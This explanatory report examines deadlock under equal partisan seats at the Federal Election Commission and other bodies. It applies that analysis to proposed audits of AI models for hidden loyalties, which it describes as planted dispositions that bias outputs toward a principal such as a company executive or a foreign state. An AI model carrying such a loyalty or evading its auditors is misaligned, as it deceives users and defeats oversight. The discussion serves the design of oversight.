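# Deadlock and mutual veto in evenly balanced partisan oversight bodies, from the Federal Election Commission to AI audits

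## Evenly balanced oversight bodies and the question they raise for AI audits

An evenly balanced oversight body is a commission, committee or board on which two political parties hold equal numbers of votes. In the United States, such bodies enforce campaign finance law, draw electoral districts, investigate members of Congress and certify election results. When the members split along party lines, the vote is tied, and the body's rules determine what happens next.

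Michigan's Board of State Canvassers has two Republican and two Democratic members. On 31 August 2022 it split 2–2 on whether to put a proposed abortion-rights amendment to the state constitution on the November ballot. Both Democrats voted yes, and both Republicans voted no, objecting that the petition's text ran words together without spaces. The tie kept the amendment off the ballot, and the campaign behind it went to the Michigan Supreme Court. On 8 September the court ordered the board to certify the amendment, and voters approved it in November. If Michigan law had offered no appeal, the two no votes would have kept the question from the voters.

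### Why legislators divide the seats equally

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the civil regulator of campaign finance in the United States, is the plainest example of an evenly balanced oversight body. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal and controversies over fundraising in presidential campaigns. It has six commissioners, and no more than three may belong to the same party (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress). Four must agree before the FEC can open an investigation, approve enforcement, issue a rule or an advisory opinion, or go to court.

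The case for this arrangement is that it keeps one party from using the commission against its opponents. A campaign finance regulator decides whether candidates have broken the law, and many of those candidates are running against the party in power. If one party held four of the six seats, it could investigate its rivals in the months before an election and leave its own candidates alone. Because each party is limited to three seats, it needs at least one vote from the other side to reach the required four. The limit matters more now that the president nominates all six commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. Under the original design, the president, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each appointed two, but the Supreme Court struck that down in 1976.

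Equal seats also make the decisions that do pass more credible. A finding against a Democratic candidate is harder to dismiss as a partisan attack if a Democratic commissioner voted for it.

The four-vote rule stops a justified case as easily as a malicious one, because three commissioners can block either without persuading anyone else. Garrett notes that four votes are sometimes hard to find even when all six commissioners are present, and that vacancies make it harder. A legislature that sets up such a body accepts that some violations will go unpunished in return for fewer abusive prosecutions. Whether that is a good trade depends on which error does more harm. People who work with the FEC also disagree about what a failed vote means. Garrett reports that some campaign lawyers treat one as an opening to test the limits of the law, because the commission found no violation, while others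 regard the question as still open.

Party labels are only a rough guide to how balanced a body is. The law caps each party at three seats on the Federal Election Commission but does not reserve three for each. Steven Walther, a former commissioner, called himself an independent and often voted with the Democrats.

### Deadlock, veto, quorum and default

A deadlock is a vote in which no proposal gets the number of votes it needs. At the FEC the threshold is four votes no matter how many commissioners vote, so 3–3, 3–2 and 2–2 counts are all deadlocks.

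A mutual veto is a rule under which each side can block a decision and neither can make one alone. It depends on the voting threshold as well as on equal seats. In a body with *n* members from each party, each side holds a veto if action needs *n* + 1 votes, but either side can act without the other if *n* votes are enough. If the rule requires only a majority of those present, the veto lasts only while everyone attends. In a six-member body, for example, one absence can turn a 3–3 tie into a 3–2 vote that carries the motion.

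A quorum is the number of members who must be in office or present for a body to act. The FEC fell from six commissioners to three between January and April 2025, and another resignation in October left two, both Democrats, who were still the only members when Garrett wrote in December. A rule the commissioners adopted in 2007 allows the FEC to handle routine matters without a quorum, such as staffing and educational guides, but a motion counts as "not approved" if every vote in the majority comes from one party. The two Democrats therefore cannot pass even a routine motion together, so the rule in effect preserves the other party's veto even when it has no commissioners.

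A tie-breaker is an extra member, a court or an official that decides when the two sides are tied, as the Michigan Supreme Court did in 2022. The default outcome is what happens when the body fails to decide. If six members, three from each party, vote 3–3 on a complaint, the result can depend on the tie-breaker and the default outcome.

| Rule for a level vote | What happens | Whom it favours | A body with such a rule |
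|---|---|---|---|
| Action needs a majority | The case usually ends without action | The accused | The FEC |
| The decision passes to someone else | A court or official decides | Whichever side expects to do better there | Virginia's redistricting commission: the state supreme court draws the maps |
| A tie counts as a yes | The complaint succeeds | The complainant | The US International Trade Commission, in cases about subsidised or unfairly cheap imports |
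| A report becomes public unless the members vote otherwise | Readers see the evidence, though no penalty follows | Those who want disclosure | The House Ethics Committee, for reports that a separate House ethics office refers to it |

Members know the default before they vote, and it affects how hard they need to bargain. A commissioner who opposes enforcement at the FEC can hold out, because a deadlock gives him the result he wants. At the International Trade Commission, a tie has the opposite effect, so an opponent of import duties has to win a fourth vote.

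### Hidden loyalties and the auditor's conflict of interest

The same arithmetic could apply to a new kind of oversight, audits that check AI models for hidden loyalties. A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, which someone has deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor is called the principal. Research papers mostly use the term "secret loyalty". The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a foreign state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals. Such a model would do its ordinary work well and bias the result only where the principal had something at stake, for instance by overlooking intelligence that incriminated the principal.

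The definition includes intent, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended side effect of the information the model had about its origins. If that is right, Grok 4 had no hidden loyalty in the strict sense. But a deliberate loyalty could look much the same from outside, so two auditors who agreed on every transcript could still disagree about whether the model had a hidden loyalty.

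Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups might use AI to seize power, names the leaders of AI projects as the most likely source of a hidden loyalty, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. This is a problem for audits because the developer usually chooses the auditor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that members of both parties backed in July, would require large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. It would bar the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose the auditor and may pay for the work.

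AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement in general because a firm that depends on developers for its fees has a reason not to press them too hard. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on third-party audits, describes cases in other industries where auditors were compromised because the organisations they audited selected, paid or employed them, and where non-disclosure agreements kept findings secret. In audits for hidden loyalties, the conflict of interest is more serious than the usual one over fees, because the executive who signs the auditor's contract might also be the principal to whom the model is secretly loyal.

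Government evaluators have this problem too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the US bodies now in a position to evaluate frontier models are all in the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to a company or a foreign power, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to their own superiors.

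### Drawing auditors from rival factions

If no single auditor is trustworthy to everyone, one response is to pick auditors who distrust each other, in equal numbers from rival political factions. For example, two auditors from faction A and two from faction B might examine a model that a government department wants to use. If the model secretly favours a leader of A, B's auditors have a strong motive to find that out, and A's auditors cannot outvote them. If the model has no hidden loyalty, A's auditors can stop B's from announcing one. The team might then issue a clearance, a formal statement that it found no hidden loyalty, signed by people who stood to gain by refusing.

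The worry is that the team would stall when it mattered. Evidence of a hidden loyalty is likely to be a pattern, such as a model that gives A's leader slightly kinder summaries than comparable figures get. B's auditors could call this a loyalty while A's put it down to the training data, even if everyone is honest. If a report needs three votes out of four, the team reports nothing, and A's two votes have protected A's leader. Outsiders may then assume that the audit found no problem.

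Weak or patchy evidence leaves more room for a partisan split, and the strength of the evidence will depend partly on how much access auditors have to the model. In a black-box audit, they can only question the model and read its answers, while in a white-box audit they can also examine its internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic experiment, three of four teams uncovered a planted objective, but Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box methods detected planted loyalties at a low rate overall.

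The risk that an evenly balanced body will fail to act depends on whom the AI is loyal to. Two American factions would probably both object to an AI loyal to a foreign government. They might divide over one loyal to a chief executive who funds one of them, and if he funds both, neither may want to investigate.

As of October 2026, no audit team of this kind is known to exist, and nobody appears to have formally proposed one. The nearest proposals do not divide seats between parties. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman propose an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own audit agency. In another version of the piece, they suggest that Congress could instead revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. Forethought recommends independent auditors and wants developers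 to share information about their models with legislators from all the major parties, but it does not propose giving those legislators a vote on the audit. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act mentions independence from the AI industry but not party balance.

Election commissions and ethics committees can therefore offer only analogies, and AI auditors have at least one advantage over them. Auditors who disagree about what a model does can sometimes run another test, whereas commissioners often disagree about what the law means, which no further investigation will settle.

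### What to compare from case to case

The stage at which a body requires votes is more informative than the number it requires. Requiring four votes to open an inquiry can end a case before anyone has gathered evidence. If four votes are required only to impose a penalty at the end, a deadlock still leaves a file that a court, a journalist or a later commission might use. The stages of an AI audit would include asking for white-box access, recording a suspicion, telling an authority and telling the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The deadline runs from the determination, so it might never start if the verifier's staff were split.

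People who design audit schemes can also set the default outcome without thinking much about ties. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that audits of frontier models should count as approved once a set time has passed after submission. The idea comes from American merger review, where companies may generally go ahead if the government has not objected by the end of a waiting period. The rule makes sense as a way to prevent delay by the licensing authority, but if it were applied to a deadlocked audit team, the model would be released.

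Who is harmed by a deadlock also matters. When Virginia's commissioners cannot agree on a map, both parties lose control of it to the court, which gives both some reason to compromise. When the FEC ties on a complaint, the commissioners who blocked it lose nothing, and the tie hurts the complainant and voters who never learn whether a candidate broke the law. If the rules let a model go ahead after a tied audit, the situation would be closer to the FEC's, because the people who rely on the model would bear the risk without knowing that the auditors had disagreed.

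## The Federal Election Commission's record of tied votes

The FEC publishes its commissioners' votes when it closes a case, so critics and defenders of its design can both count how often it deadlocks. Their totals differ widely, partly because one complaint can lead to several votes, each requiring agreement from four of the six commissioners.

### The path of a complaint

Most enforcement cases begin with a sworn complaint, which may come from a rival campaign. The FEC's own auditors and other government agencies can also refer cases, and a campaign can report itself. According to *The Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2015), the FEC's nonpartisan staff lawyers send the complaint to the accused person or group (the respondent), who has 15 days to reply. The lawyers then recommend that the commissioners find "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law or is about to, find no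 reason to believe it, or dismiss the case to save resources for others.

If all the commissioners accept this advice and none asks for a discussion, it passes "on tally", without a meeting. If any commissioner objects, the case goes to an executive session, where the commissioners debate and vote in private. Simpler cases are handled differently. Campaigns that file reports late pay fines from a fixed scale, and another programme settles minor disputes by negotiation.

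In the cases that remain, three commissioners can stop the process at four points.

| Decision | What four votes allow | What happens if three members refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe | The lawyers investigate, or open settlement talks if the facts are already clear | Nobody gathers more evidence, and the case usually closes |
| Probable cause | Formal settlement talks, usually for 30 to 90 days | The investigation ends without a finding |
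| Settlement | The respondent pays a civil penalty or accepts other terms | The agreement fails, even if the respondent has signed it |
| Lawsuit | The FEC sues a respondent who will not settle | The FEC cannot make the respondent pay |

The FEC does not impose fines outside its late-filing programme. It can only negotiate a penalty and sue if the talks fail, so a respondent who expects three commissioners to vote against suing has little reason to offer much.

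A finding of reason to believe lets the staff investigate whether the respondent broke the law, but does not mean that the respondent did. *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (Ravel, 2017) puts the standard of proof below the "preponderance of the evidence" that courts use in civil cases. Ravel was a commissioner when she published it, and she often voted with the losing side in the cases she describes.

Three commissioners can also undo a case that is nearly finished. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* (2009) gives two examples from 2008. The November Fund, a political group, had signed a settlement when a deadlock led the FEC to reject it. Another deadlock forced the FEC to refund a penalty paid by the campaign of Arjinderpal Sekhon, a former congressional candidate.

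Evidence does not necessarily break a tie either. Ravel describes the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit group that told the tax authorities it had no plans to spend money on elections, but spent $4.77 million on political advertisements in 2010. The FEC's commissioners deadlocked on whether it should have registered as a political committee, but agreed unanimously to investigate whether it had failed to report its spending. The investigators found that the group had spent at least 85% of its money that year on the advertisements. The staff lawyers again recommended action, and the commissioners again split 3–3. A motion to open settlement talks failed by the same vote.

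Delay can have the same effect as a veto, because the FEC has only five years to act on a violation. In one set of cases, watchdog groups alleged that donors had hidden their identities by using limited liability companies to give to super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums. Some of the money supported Mitt Romney and some supported Barack Obama. Ravel and two colleagues moved to investigate more than ten times over almost four years, and every motion failed.

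### Rival counts of the deadlocks

Ravel's office counted the votes in every case that the FEC closed between 2006 and 2016. It left out votes to close a file and send the parties their letters, which usually pass easily, and called the rest substantive. Deadlocks rose from 2.9% of substantive votes in cases closed in 2006 to 30% in 2016. The share of cases with at least one deadlock rose from 4.2% to 37.5%, and the share that closed because of a deadlock rose from zero to 12.5%. The office grouped votes by the year the case closed, so each year's figures include votes from earlier years. Some of the cases closed in 2006 dated from the 1990s. The figures show a large increase but are a poor guide to when it began.

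The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, counted cases instead of votes. It found deadlocks in 24 of the 183 cases (13.1%) that the FEC closed after full review between July 2008 and June 2009. Including late-filing fines and negotiated settlements, none of which deadlocked, lowered the rate to 5.9%. Garrett later found deadlocks in 24.4% of the full-review cases closed in 2014. Ravel cites the two results as evidence that the rate nearly doubled, but the studies used different definitions of deadlock. The earlier study counted only deadlocks that halted action on a case, whereas the later one counted any case with a vote that fell short of a four-member majority. Some of the increase could come from this difference.

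Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, produced a longer series. In *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, Holman and Winchester count 9 deadlocks in 1,036 enforcement votes in 2003 (0.9%), 42 in 263 in 2009, and 132 in 386 in 2019 (34.2%). A loss of easy votes might have pushed up the percentage as the total fell, but it cannot explain why the number of deadlocks rose almost fifteenfold.

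The Republican commissioners responded in September 2016 with their own count of 394 votes from that year, reporting that 86% had bipartisan majorities and 78% were unanimous. Ravel objected that the total included 20 votes to approve minutes, dozens on staffing and more than 50 on late-filing fines. Excluding the minutes and about 50 fines would raise the deadlock rate from 14% to roughly 17%, and excluding the staffing votes would raise it further. The 17% rate is still well below Ravel's 30%, but her figure also covers votes from earlier years.

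The rates for 2014 depend heavily on the method. Lee Goodman, one of the Republicans behind the 86% figure, had published his own rates for that year. Smith (2019), in *Oversight of the Federal Election Commission*, compares them with Ravel's and complains that neither commissioner had released the underlying data. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, was testifying to a House committee as head of the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many campaign finance rules.

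| Who counted | What they counted in 2014 | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | Votes on all matters | 7% |
| Holman and Winchester | Votes on proposed enforcement | 11.4% |
| Goodman | Votes on enforcement, audits, advisory opinions and similar matters | 14% |
| Ravel, as Smith quotes her | Substantive votes | 20% |
| Garrett | Closed cases with at least one vote short of a four-member majority | 24.4% |

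Smith's best example uses 2018 figures from Petersen and Hunter, two Republican commissioners, who reported that 51 of the cases closed that year had at least one deadlock. That was 59% of the 86 cases the commissioners had discussed in executive session. Including another 108 cases that had passed by tally vote lowers the rate to 26%. Smith then added late-filing fines and negotiated settlements, which lowered it to 15% and implies a total of about 340 cases. Smith said the country could live with 15%.

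The three rates are all correct, but they measure different things. The 15% rate covers the FEC's whole workload, much of which leaves little to argue about, such as reports filed late. The 59% rate better shows how an evenly balanced body handles disagreement, because a case reaches executive session when somebody objects or asks for a discussion. But it overstates deadlock by counting any case in which a vote failed, perhaps over the size of a penalty, even if the commissioners later agreed.

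A stricter measure counts only cases in which every vote failed, apart from the vote to close the file. Weintraub (2019), in *Supplementary Responses*, put these at 16% of the cases discussed in executive session, compared with 51% that had at least one deadlock. Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who chaired the commission at the time, argued that much of the trouble lay in cases that deadlocked on some votes but not all. For example, the case of the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity included a unanimous vote to investigate, so the stricter measure would exclude it, yet it ended with no penalty.

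### The record from 2021 to 2025

The commission lacked a quorum for most of 2020 and regained it that December. In *Supplemental Responses*, Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor gave the House data that FEC staff had compiled for April 2019 to April 2023. Of the 451 closed cases that went to executive session, 289 (64%) had at least one deadlock. In 64 cases (14%), every vote failed, not counting the vote to close the file. The commissioners pointed out that another 168 cases had passed on tally. Including them would lower the two rates to 46.7% and 10.3%.

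The numbers improved over the period.

| Period | Closed cases discussed in executive session | With at least one deadlock | With every vote deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2019 | 85 | 72 | 20 |
| 2021 | 200 | 137 | 28 |
| 2022 | 173 | 101 | 22 |
| January to April 2023 | 22 | 11 | 1 |

The last row covers only four months and very few cases, so its single wholly deadlocked case is weak evidence of a trend. The table follows the FEC's usual convention of treating a motion that loses 2–4 as a decision rather than a deadlock, because four members agreed to reject it. The House committee had asked for every vote without four in favour. Counting all such votes would raise the overall share from 64% to 69%.

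Cooksey and colleagues also argued that the figures overstate division. Commissioners sometimes propose a motion they expect to lose, to test support or record their first preference, and then agree on something else. In a complaint involving congressional candidate Pingree's campaign, for example, the commissioners voted 1–5 against dismissal, then voted unanimously several times and reached a settlement with a substantial penalty. This is a fair objection to the broader count, but it does not explain why some cases end with every vote deadlocked.

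No published count using the same method appears to cover the period after April 2023, but the commission's voting had changed by then. Dara Lindenbaum, a Democratic election lawyer whom President Biden appointed, took her seat in August 2022. The Daily Beast's *She's Trying to Fix the Federal Election Commission* describes a batch of cases from that year in which the Democrats had voted to go ahead and the Republicans had not. Lindenbaum then joined the three Republicans to dismiss the cases and close the files. Mother Jones reported that transparency campaigners were livid.

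The alliance later extended to the rules themselves. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* describes a bloc of three Republicans and one Democrat that was rolling back limits on how politicians, parties and super PACs raise and spend money. In an article that Portside republished, Sean Cooksey, by then the chairman, said, "The deregulators are winning." But in one 3–3 vote during his chairmanship, which Common Dreams reported, Lindenbaum and the other two Democrats blocked a Republican proposal that would have made it easier for donors to stay anonymous.

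A lower deadlock rate in these years would therefore not mean that the FEC was enforcing the law more often. If a fourth commissioner votes to dismiss a case that would otherwise have tied, the respondent still avoids a penalty, but the dismissal is counted as a bipartisan decision. The FEC reports settlements in 22 of 194 cases closed in 2021, 39 of 243 in 2022, 32 of 116 in 2023, 26 of 134 in 2024 and 25 of 148 in 2025. The share rose to 28% in 2023 and then fell to 17% in 2025, which does not clearly indicate stronger or weaker enforcement. The commission lost its quorum again in the spring of 2025.

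### Why deadlocks became more common

The four-vote rule did not change while the deadlock rate rose, so something else must have caused the increase. The rise began in 2008, which is a clue to its cause. Smith cites studies that found deadlocks in 2.6% of votes between 1993 and 1999 and in 2.8% of enforcement votes between 1996 and 2006. Holman and Winchester counted 2 deadlocks in 612 enforcement votes in 2007, 14 in 140 in 2008, and 42 in 263 in 2009.

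The FEC's advisory opinions, which tell campaigns whether something they plan to do is legal, show a similar break. According to the Brennan Center's *New Findings* (2019), the commission failed to answer at least part of 4.9% of requests a year between 1975 and 2007, and 24.1% a year from 2008. The Brennan Center, which wants to restructure the FEC, reviewed all 1,996 requests up to 2018.

#### Protecting their own party

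In every deadlocked case that the Congressional Research Service examined from 2008–09, the commissioners divided by party, with Democrats voting for more enforcement and Republicans for less. The respondents included the Romney and Lindsey Graham campaigns. They also included the Democrats' congressional campaign committee, the prominent Democratic donor George Soros, and Kirsten Gillibrand, then a Democratic member of the House. This record is a poor fit for the most cynical explanation, that commissioners block cases against their own party, because Republicans who simply wanted to help their party would have voted to pursue those last three.

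Later cases also involve both sides. The Federal Election Commission's *Table of MURs with some deadlocked votes* lists several complaints against Obama's campaign and one against American Crossroads, a conservative group. Ravel describes a union accused in 2010 of coercing staff to campaign for Colleen Hanabusa, a Democratic candidate for Congress. The three Republican commissioners voted against investigating it.

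These votes could still reflect a less direct form of self-interest. If one party's allies depend more on undisclosed donations, that party gains from weak disclosure rules even when its commissioners apply them to everyone. Several of the groups in Ravel's examples were spending to help Republicans. Smith replies that by 2018 the largest groups that did not name their donors included Planned Parenthood, gun control campaigners and the US Chamber of Commerce, so the advantage no longer went to only one party.

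#### Disagreement about the law

Commissioners also disagree about what the law prohibits. NationofChange's *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges in letters* (2019) reported on two opposing accounts of the agency that commissioners sent Congress that year. Matthew Petersen and Caroline Hunter, both Republicans, complained that people mistook their concern about free speech and the rule of law for hostility to enforcement. Weintraub blamed colleagues she considered ideologically opposed to the agency and the law it enforces.

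Many of the commissioners' disputes concern which groups have to register as political committees and report their donors. A group must register if it raises or spends more than $1,000 a year on elections and its major purpose is to elect candidates. The $1,000 threshold is easy to check, but commissioners can disagree about a group's major purpose. Americans for Job Security put about 76.5% of its 2010 spending into federal campaigns. The staff lawyers wanted an investigation, three commissioners refused, and a federal court later held that the refusal was contrary to law.

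Commissioners also disagree about how much evidence should be enough to start an investigation. Ravel accuses the Republicans of demanding more than the "reason to believe" standard requires, so that a case fails for lack of proof that only an investigation could supply. Auditors who suspect that an AI model has a hidden loyalty could have the same dispute. Some might want to examine its internal workings after a few odd answers, while others might want clearer signs first.

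The pattern in advisory opinions supports this explanation, because nobody is accused in them and commissioners have less reason to shield anyone. The law also became less settled in 2010, when the *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* rulings allowed companies and super PACs to spend far more on elections. But deadlocks had begun to increase two years earlier, so the rulings can explain only part of the rise.

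#### More partisan appointees

A change in membership fits the dates better. On 24 June 2008 the Senate confirmed five of the six commissioners, four of them newcomers, after the FEC had spent six months without a quorum. One newcomer, the Republican Donald McGahn, later said that he would "plead guilty as charged" to not enforcing the law as Congress had passed it, and that he meant to enforce it as the courts had interpreted it.

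Party leaders in Congress can influence the president's nominations. Smith recounts that the Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, recommended Steven Walther, who had been Reid's lawyer in an election recount. A president who has to fill the other party's seats might prefer a moderate, but if that party's leaders choose the nominees, the seats are more likely to go to people whose views the leaders already know.

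Ravel cites an NBC News analysis of votes on whether to open investigations in cases closed from 2015. The three Republicans voted together 98% of the time and split only when Goodman stood aside from a case. The other three commissioners voted together 87% of the time.

For *The Toothless Tiger*, political scientist Karen Sebold coded 3,761 decisions from December 2002 to December 2020 and grouped them by who was serving. The early groups of commissioners reached four votes in at least 95% of decisions. The group that took office in mid-2008 did so in about 83%, and by 2018–19 the figure was around 65%.

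Sebold also found that vacancies made agreement harder, since a commission with four members must be unanimous to act. Each additional commissioner was associated with a rise of about ten percentage points in the rate of agreement. This estimate is based on only 14 line-ups, three of which had no quorum and could not have reached four votes even if every member agreed.

Vacancies do not explain the whole decline. The commission had all six members in both 2002–05 and 2013–17, but in the later period it failed to reach four votes in about 28% of decisions. Sebold attributes much of the change to polarisation in American politics generally, though the paper's evidence is vote counts rather than direct measures of the commissioners' views.

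The ties probably resulted from both disagreement about the law and a change in who was appointed. The parties developed sharper and more opposed views about political money, and the people they sent to the FEC after 2008 were less willing to compromise on them. Lindenbaum's arrival is further evidence that membership matters, since one commissioner with different views was enough to break many of the ties under the same rule.

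### Whether a tie is a safeguard or a failure

Defenders of the FEC's design see ties as part of its purpose. "Congress set this place up to gridlock," Goodman told the *New York Times*. Smith quotes Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat, who warned when Congress was creating the agency that future presidents might use it to harass opponents and repeat the abuses of Watergate.

Smith argues that the commission should not act on a tied vote, whatever the reason for the tie. If the commissioners are too partisan to agree, as critics say, then adding a seventh member would give one party control over investigations of the other. If they are experts who have considered the case honestly, an even split suggests that the law is unclear. He expects most ties to come in the hardest and most controversial cases, where the danger of partisan abuse is also greatest.

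Smith compares the FEC with the Federal Communications Commission, the five-member broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which decided 26% of its major orders by a 3–2 party-line vote under one recent chairman. He argues that a telecoms company can tolerate this, but that the public would stop regarding the FEC as legitimate if it punished candidates in a quarter of its cases on the votes of one party. He notes that critics also rely on bipartisan votes when it suits them. One group that condemned the 3–3 structure answered Republican complaints of bias by pointing out that no investigation could have started without a Republican vote.

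Smith also questions whether a tie does any distinctive harm in an enforcement case, since the complaint fails just as it would if a five-member commission voted 3–2 to dismiss it. People who complain about deadlock, he suggests, are mostly complaining that they lost. He is less comfortable with ties on advisory opinions, because the person who asked could face prosecution for going ahead and still does not know whether the plan is legal. He also points out that supporters of regulation use the veto too. For nearly five years, they held up the repeal of rules that *Citizens United* had made obsolete because they wanted new disclosure rules in the same package.

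Weintraub replied that the commission is good at finding majorities to dismiss complaints against people who have done nothing wrong, but that it is also supposed to find majorities against people who have done something wrong. A high overall rate of agreement can hide the difference between these two kinds of cases.

The voting pattern from 2008–09 also weakens the claim that ties were preventing partisan prosecutions, because the Democratic commissioners voted to pursue Soros, Gillibrand and their own party's campaign committee as well as Republicans. Smith could answer that the veto deters commissioners from proposing one-sided prosecutions, which they know would fail. That may be true, but it cannot be tested with vote counts, because cases that nobody proposes leave no record.

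When one party generally wants more enforcement than the other, equal seats favor the party that wants less, because it wins every tie. Ravel argues that the threat of a deadlock also weakens the cases that succeed, because commissioners who want a strong penalty accept a small one to get a fourth vote. Civil penalties in full-review cases fell from more than $5.5 million in 2006 to about $595,000 in 2016. Garrett cautions that the totals of the mid-2000s probably included some unusually large settlements, and that campaigns may also have become better at following the rules.

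Smith called the recent increase in deadlocks "likely temporary". The share of cases in executive session with at least one deadlock rose from 50.6% between 2012 and early 2019 to 64% over the next four years. However, the share that deadlocked on every vote fell from 2019 to 2023, which partly supports his view.

The case for a safeguard is also stronger for penalties than for investigations. A law could let three votes open an investigation and still require four for a settlement or a lawsuit, which would keep a partisan majority from punishing a candidate. Defenders of the present rule could reply that an investigation is itself a burden, and that a campaign that has to answer subpoenas before an election has already been harmed. The law partly addresses this by barring the FEC from discussing a case until it is closed, but the people who filed the complaint can still publicise it, and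 they often do.

Most reformers want to change the number of seats instead. The Brennan Center proposes an odd number of commissioners, with at least one political independent. Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) reports that Democrats at a House hearing that September also called for a different membership. Sebold thinks a smaller commission would make matters worse, because the present rule still prevents one party from running the agency alone. In his 2019 testimony, Smith asked the Democratic majority whether it would be happy with a commission whose partisan majority President Trump had appointed. He also noted that the bill the House had passed to restructure the FEC would take effect only after the next presidential election.

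An independent member would help only if both parties accepted the person as independent. Republicans had little reason to see Walther that way, since he owed his seat to Reid's recommendation.

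## What happens after the Federal Election Commission ties or loses its quorum

A tied vote at the FEC stops an investigation but doesn't close the case. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most disputes about the FEC, explained in *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc.* (2024) that the complaint stays open until a majority of the sitting members votes to dismiss it. That vote has usually passed easily, so most tied cases are closed.

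| Motion | Votes needed | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find reason to believe | Four | No investigation starts, but the complaint stays open |
| Find no reason to believe | Four | The complaint stays open |
| Dismiss the complaint | A majority of sitting members | The complaint stays open and the votes stay secret |
| Defend the FEC in court | Four | Nobody appears for the FEC, and the complainant may win by default |

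The Federal Election Campaign Act, which the FEC enforces, lets a complainant ask a court to declare a dismissal "contrary to law". Most other federal agencies can decline to enforce a law without answering to a judge. If the judge agrees with the complainant, the court can give the FEC 30 days to comply with the ruling. If the FEC does not comply, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

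A judge reviewing a dismissal needs to know the reason for it, and a commission that split 3–3 has no single reason. Under two D.C. Circuit decisions from 1987 and 1988, the commissioners who voted against proceeding write a statement, and judges treat it as the reasoning of the whole commission. Writing for the same court, Judge Randolph (2018) called this a "rather apparent fiction" and asked what a court should do if one commissioner thought the law did not cover the conduct, another found the evidence too weak, and the third considered the violation trivial.

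The rule helps the commissioners who blocked the case, because their account becomes the FEC's official one even if the staff lawyers and the other three commissioners disagreed. But they have to give their reasons in time. Bloomberg Law's *FEC Complaint Alleging Trump Election Fraud Revived on Appeal* (2023) describes a complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign and an allied super PAC. The FEC closed the case after a 3–2 vote to investigate fell short, but the D.C. Circuit revived it, ruling that an explanation filed after the fact was not enough.

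### The Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity

The FEC tied on the case of the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit group, both before and after investigating it. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog organisation, had complained in 2011 about the group's advertisements in the 2010 elections. Political committee status would have required the group to name everyone who gave it more than $200, but the commissioners agreed to investigate only whether it had reported its spending.

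The investigators had trouble finding anyone who admitted to running the group. Its listed president said he was the "creative person" and placed television advertisements. The treasurer had done some accounting and thought he had probably never dealt with the president. The group's lawyer said he did not know who was in charge. When the investigators tried to subpoena a firm that had supposedly produced material unrelated to campaigns, they found that it had never rented the offices at its address and that the real tenant was a well-known political strategist.

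The group stated its purpose more clearly in its planning documents, where it set a goal of affecting the outcome of selected Senate races and discussed supporting Republican candidates in key districts. The staff lawyers calculated that at least 61% of the group's spending went to communications about federal elections. Ravel's figure for the advertisements, at least 85%, is higher, probably because the two counts include different payments. The blocking commissioners questioned, for example, whether commissions paid to political strategists should count.

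After the second tie, in 2015, the commissioners closed the file. The three who had voted no explained that the time limit for a case had expired or was about to. The group had filed termination papers with the tax authorities four years earlier and had no money, no lawyer and nobody who could legally act for it. They also said the case raised new legal questions that the FEC had no time to decide.

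These were sensible reasons not to spend more money on the case in 2015, but the FEC was partly responsible for them. It had held the complaint for four years and limited its investigation to the narrower question. The three commissioners also wrote that the investigation "did not definitely resolve" whether there was reason to believe the group was a political committee, though the law does not require that much certainty at the first vote.

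CREW sued and lost in the district court, then lost again in the D.C. Circuit in June 2018, by two votes to one. Judge Randolph, joined by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision. It held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency is better placed to judge its chances of success and how else it could spend its money. Under the Act, the FEC "may" sue after four votes, and the majority concluded that this wording sets no limit a judge could apply.

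CREW argued that a discretionary dismissal should at least allow a private group to bring the case itself. The majority replied that a private group can sue only after a court finds the dismissal unlawful, and that courts cannot review the discretion behind it. It added that even if the three commissioners had misread the law, judges could not review that error on its own, because they had no power to review the decision.

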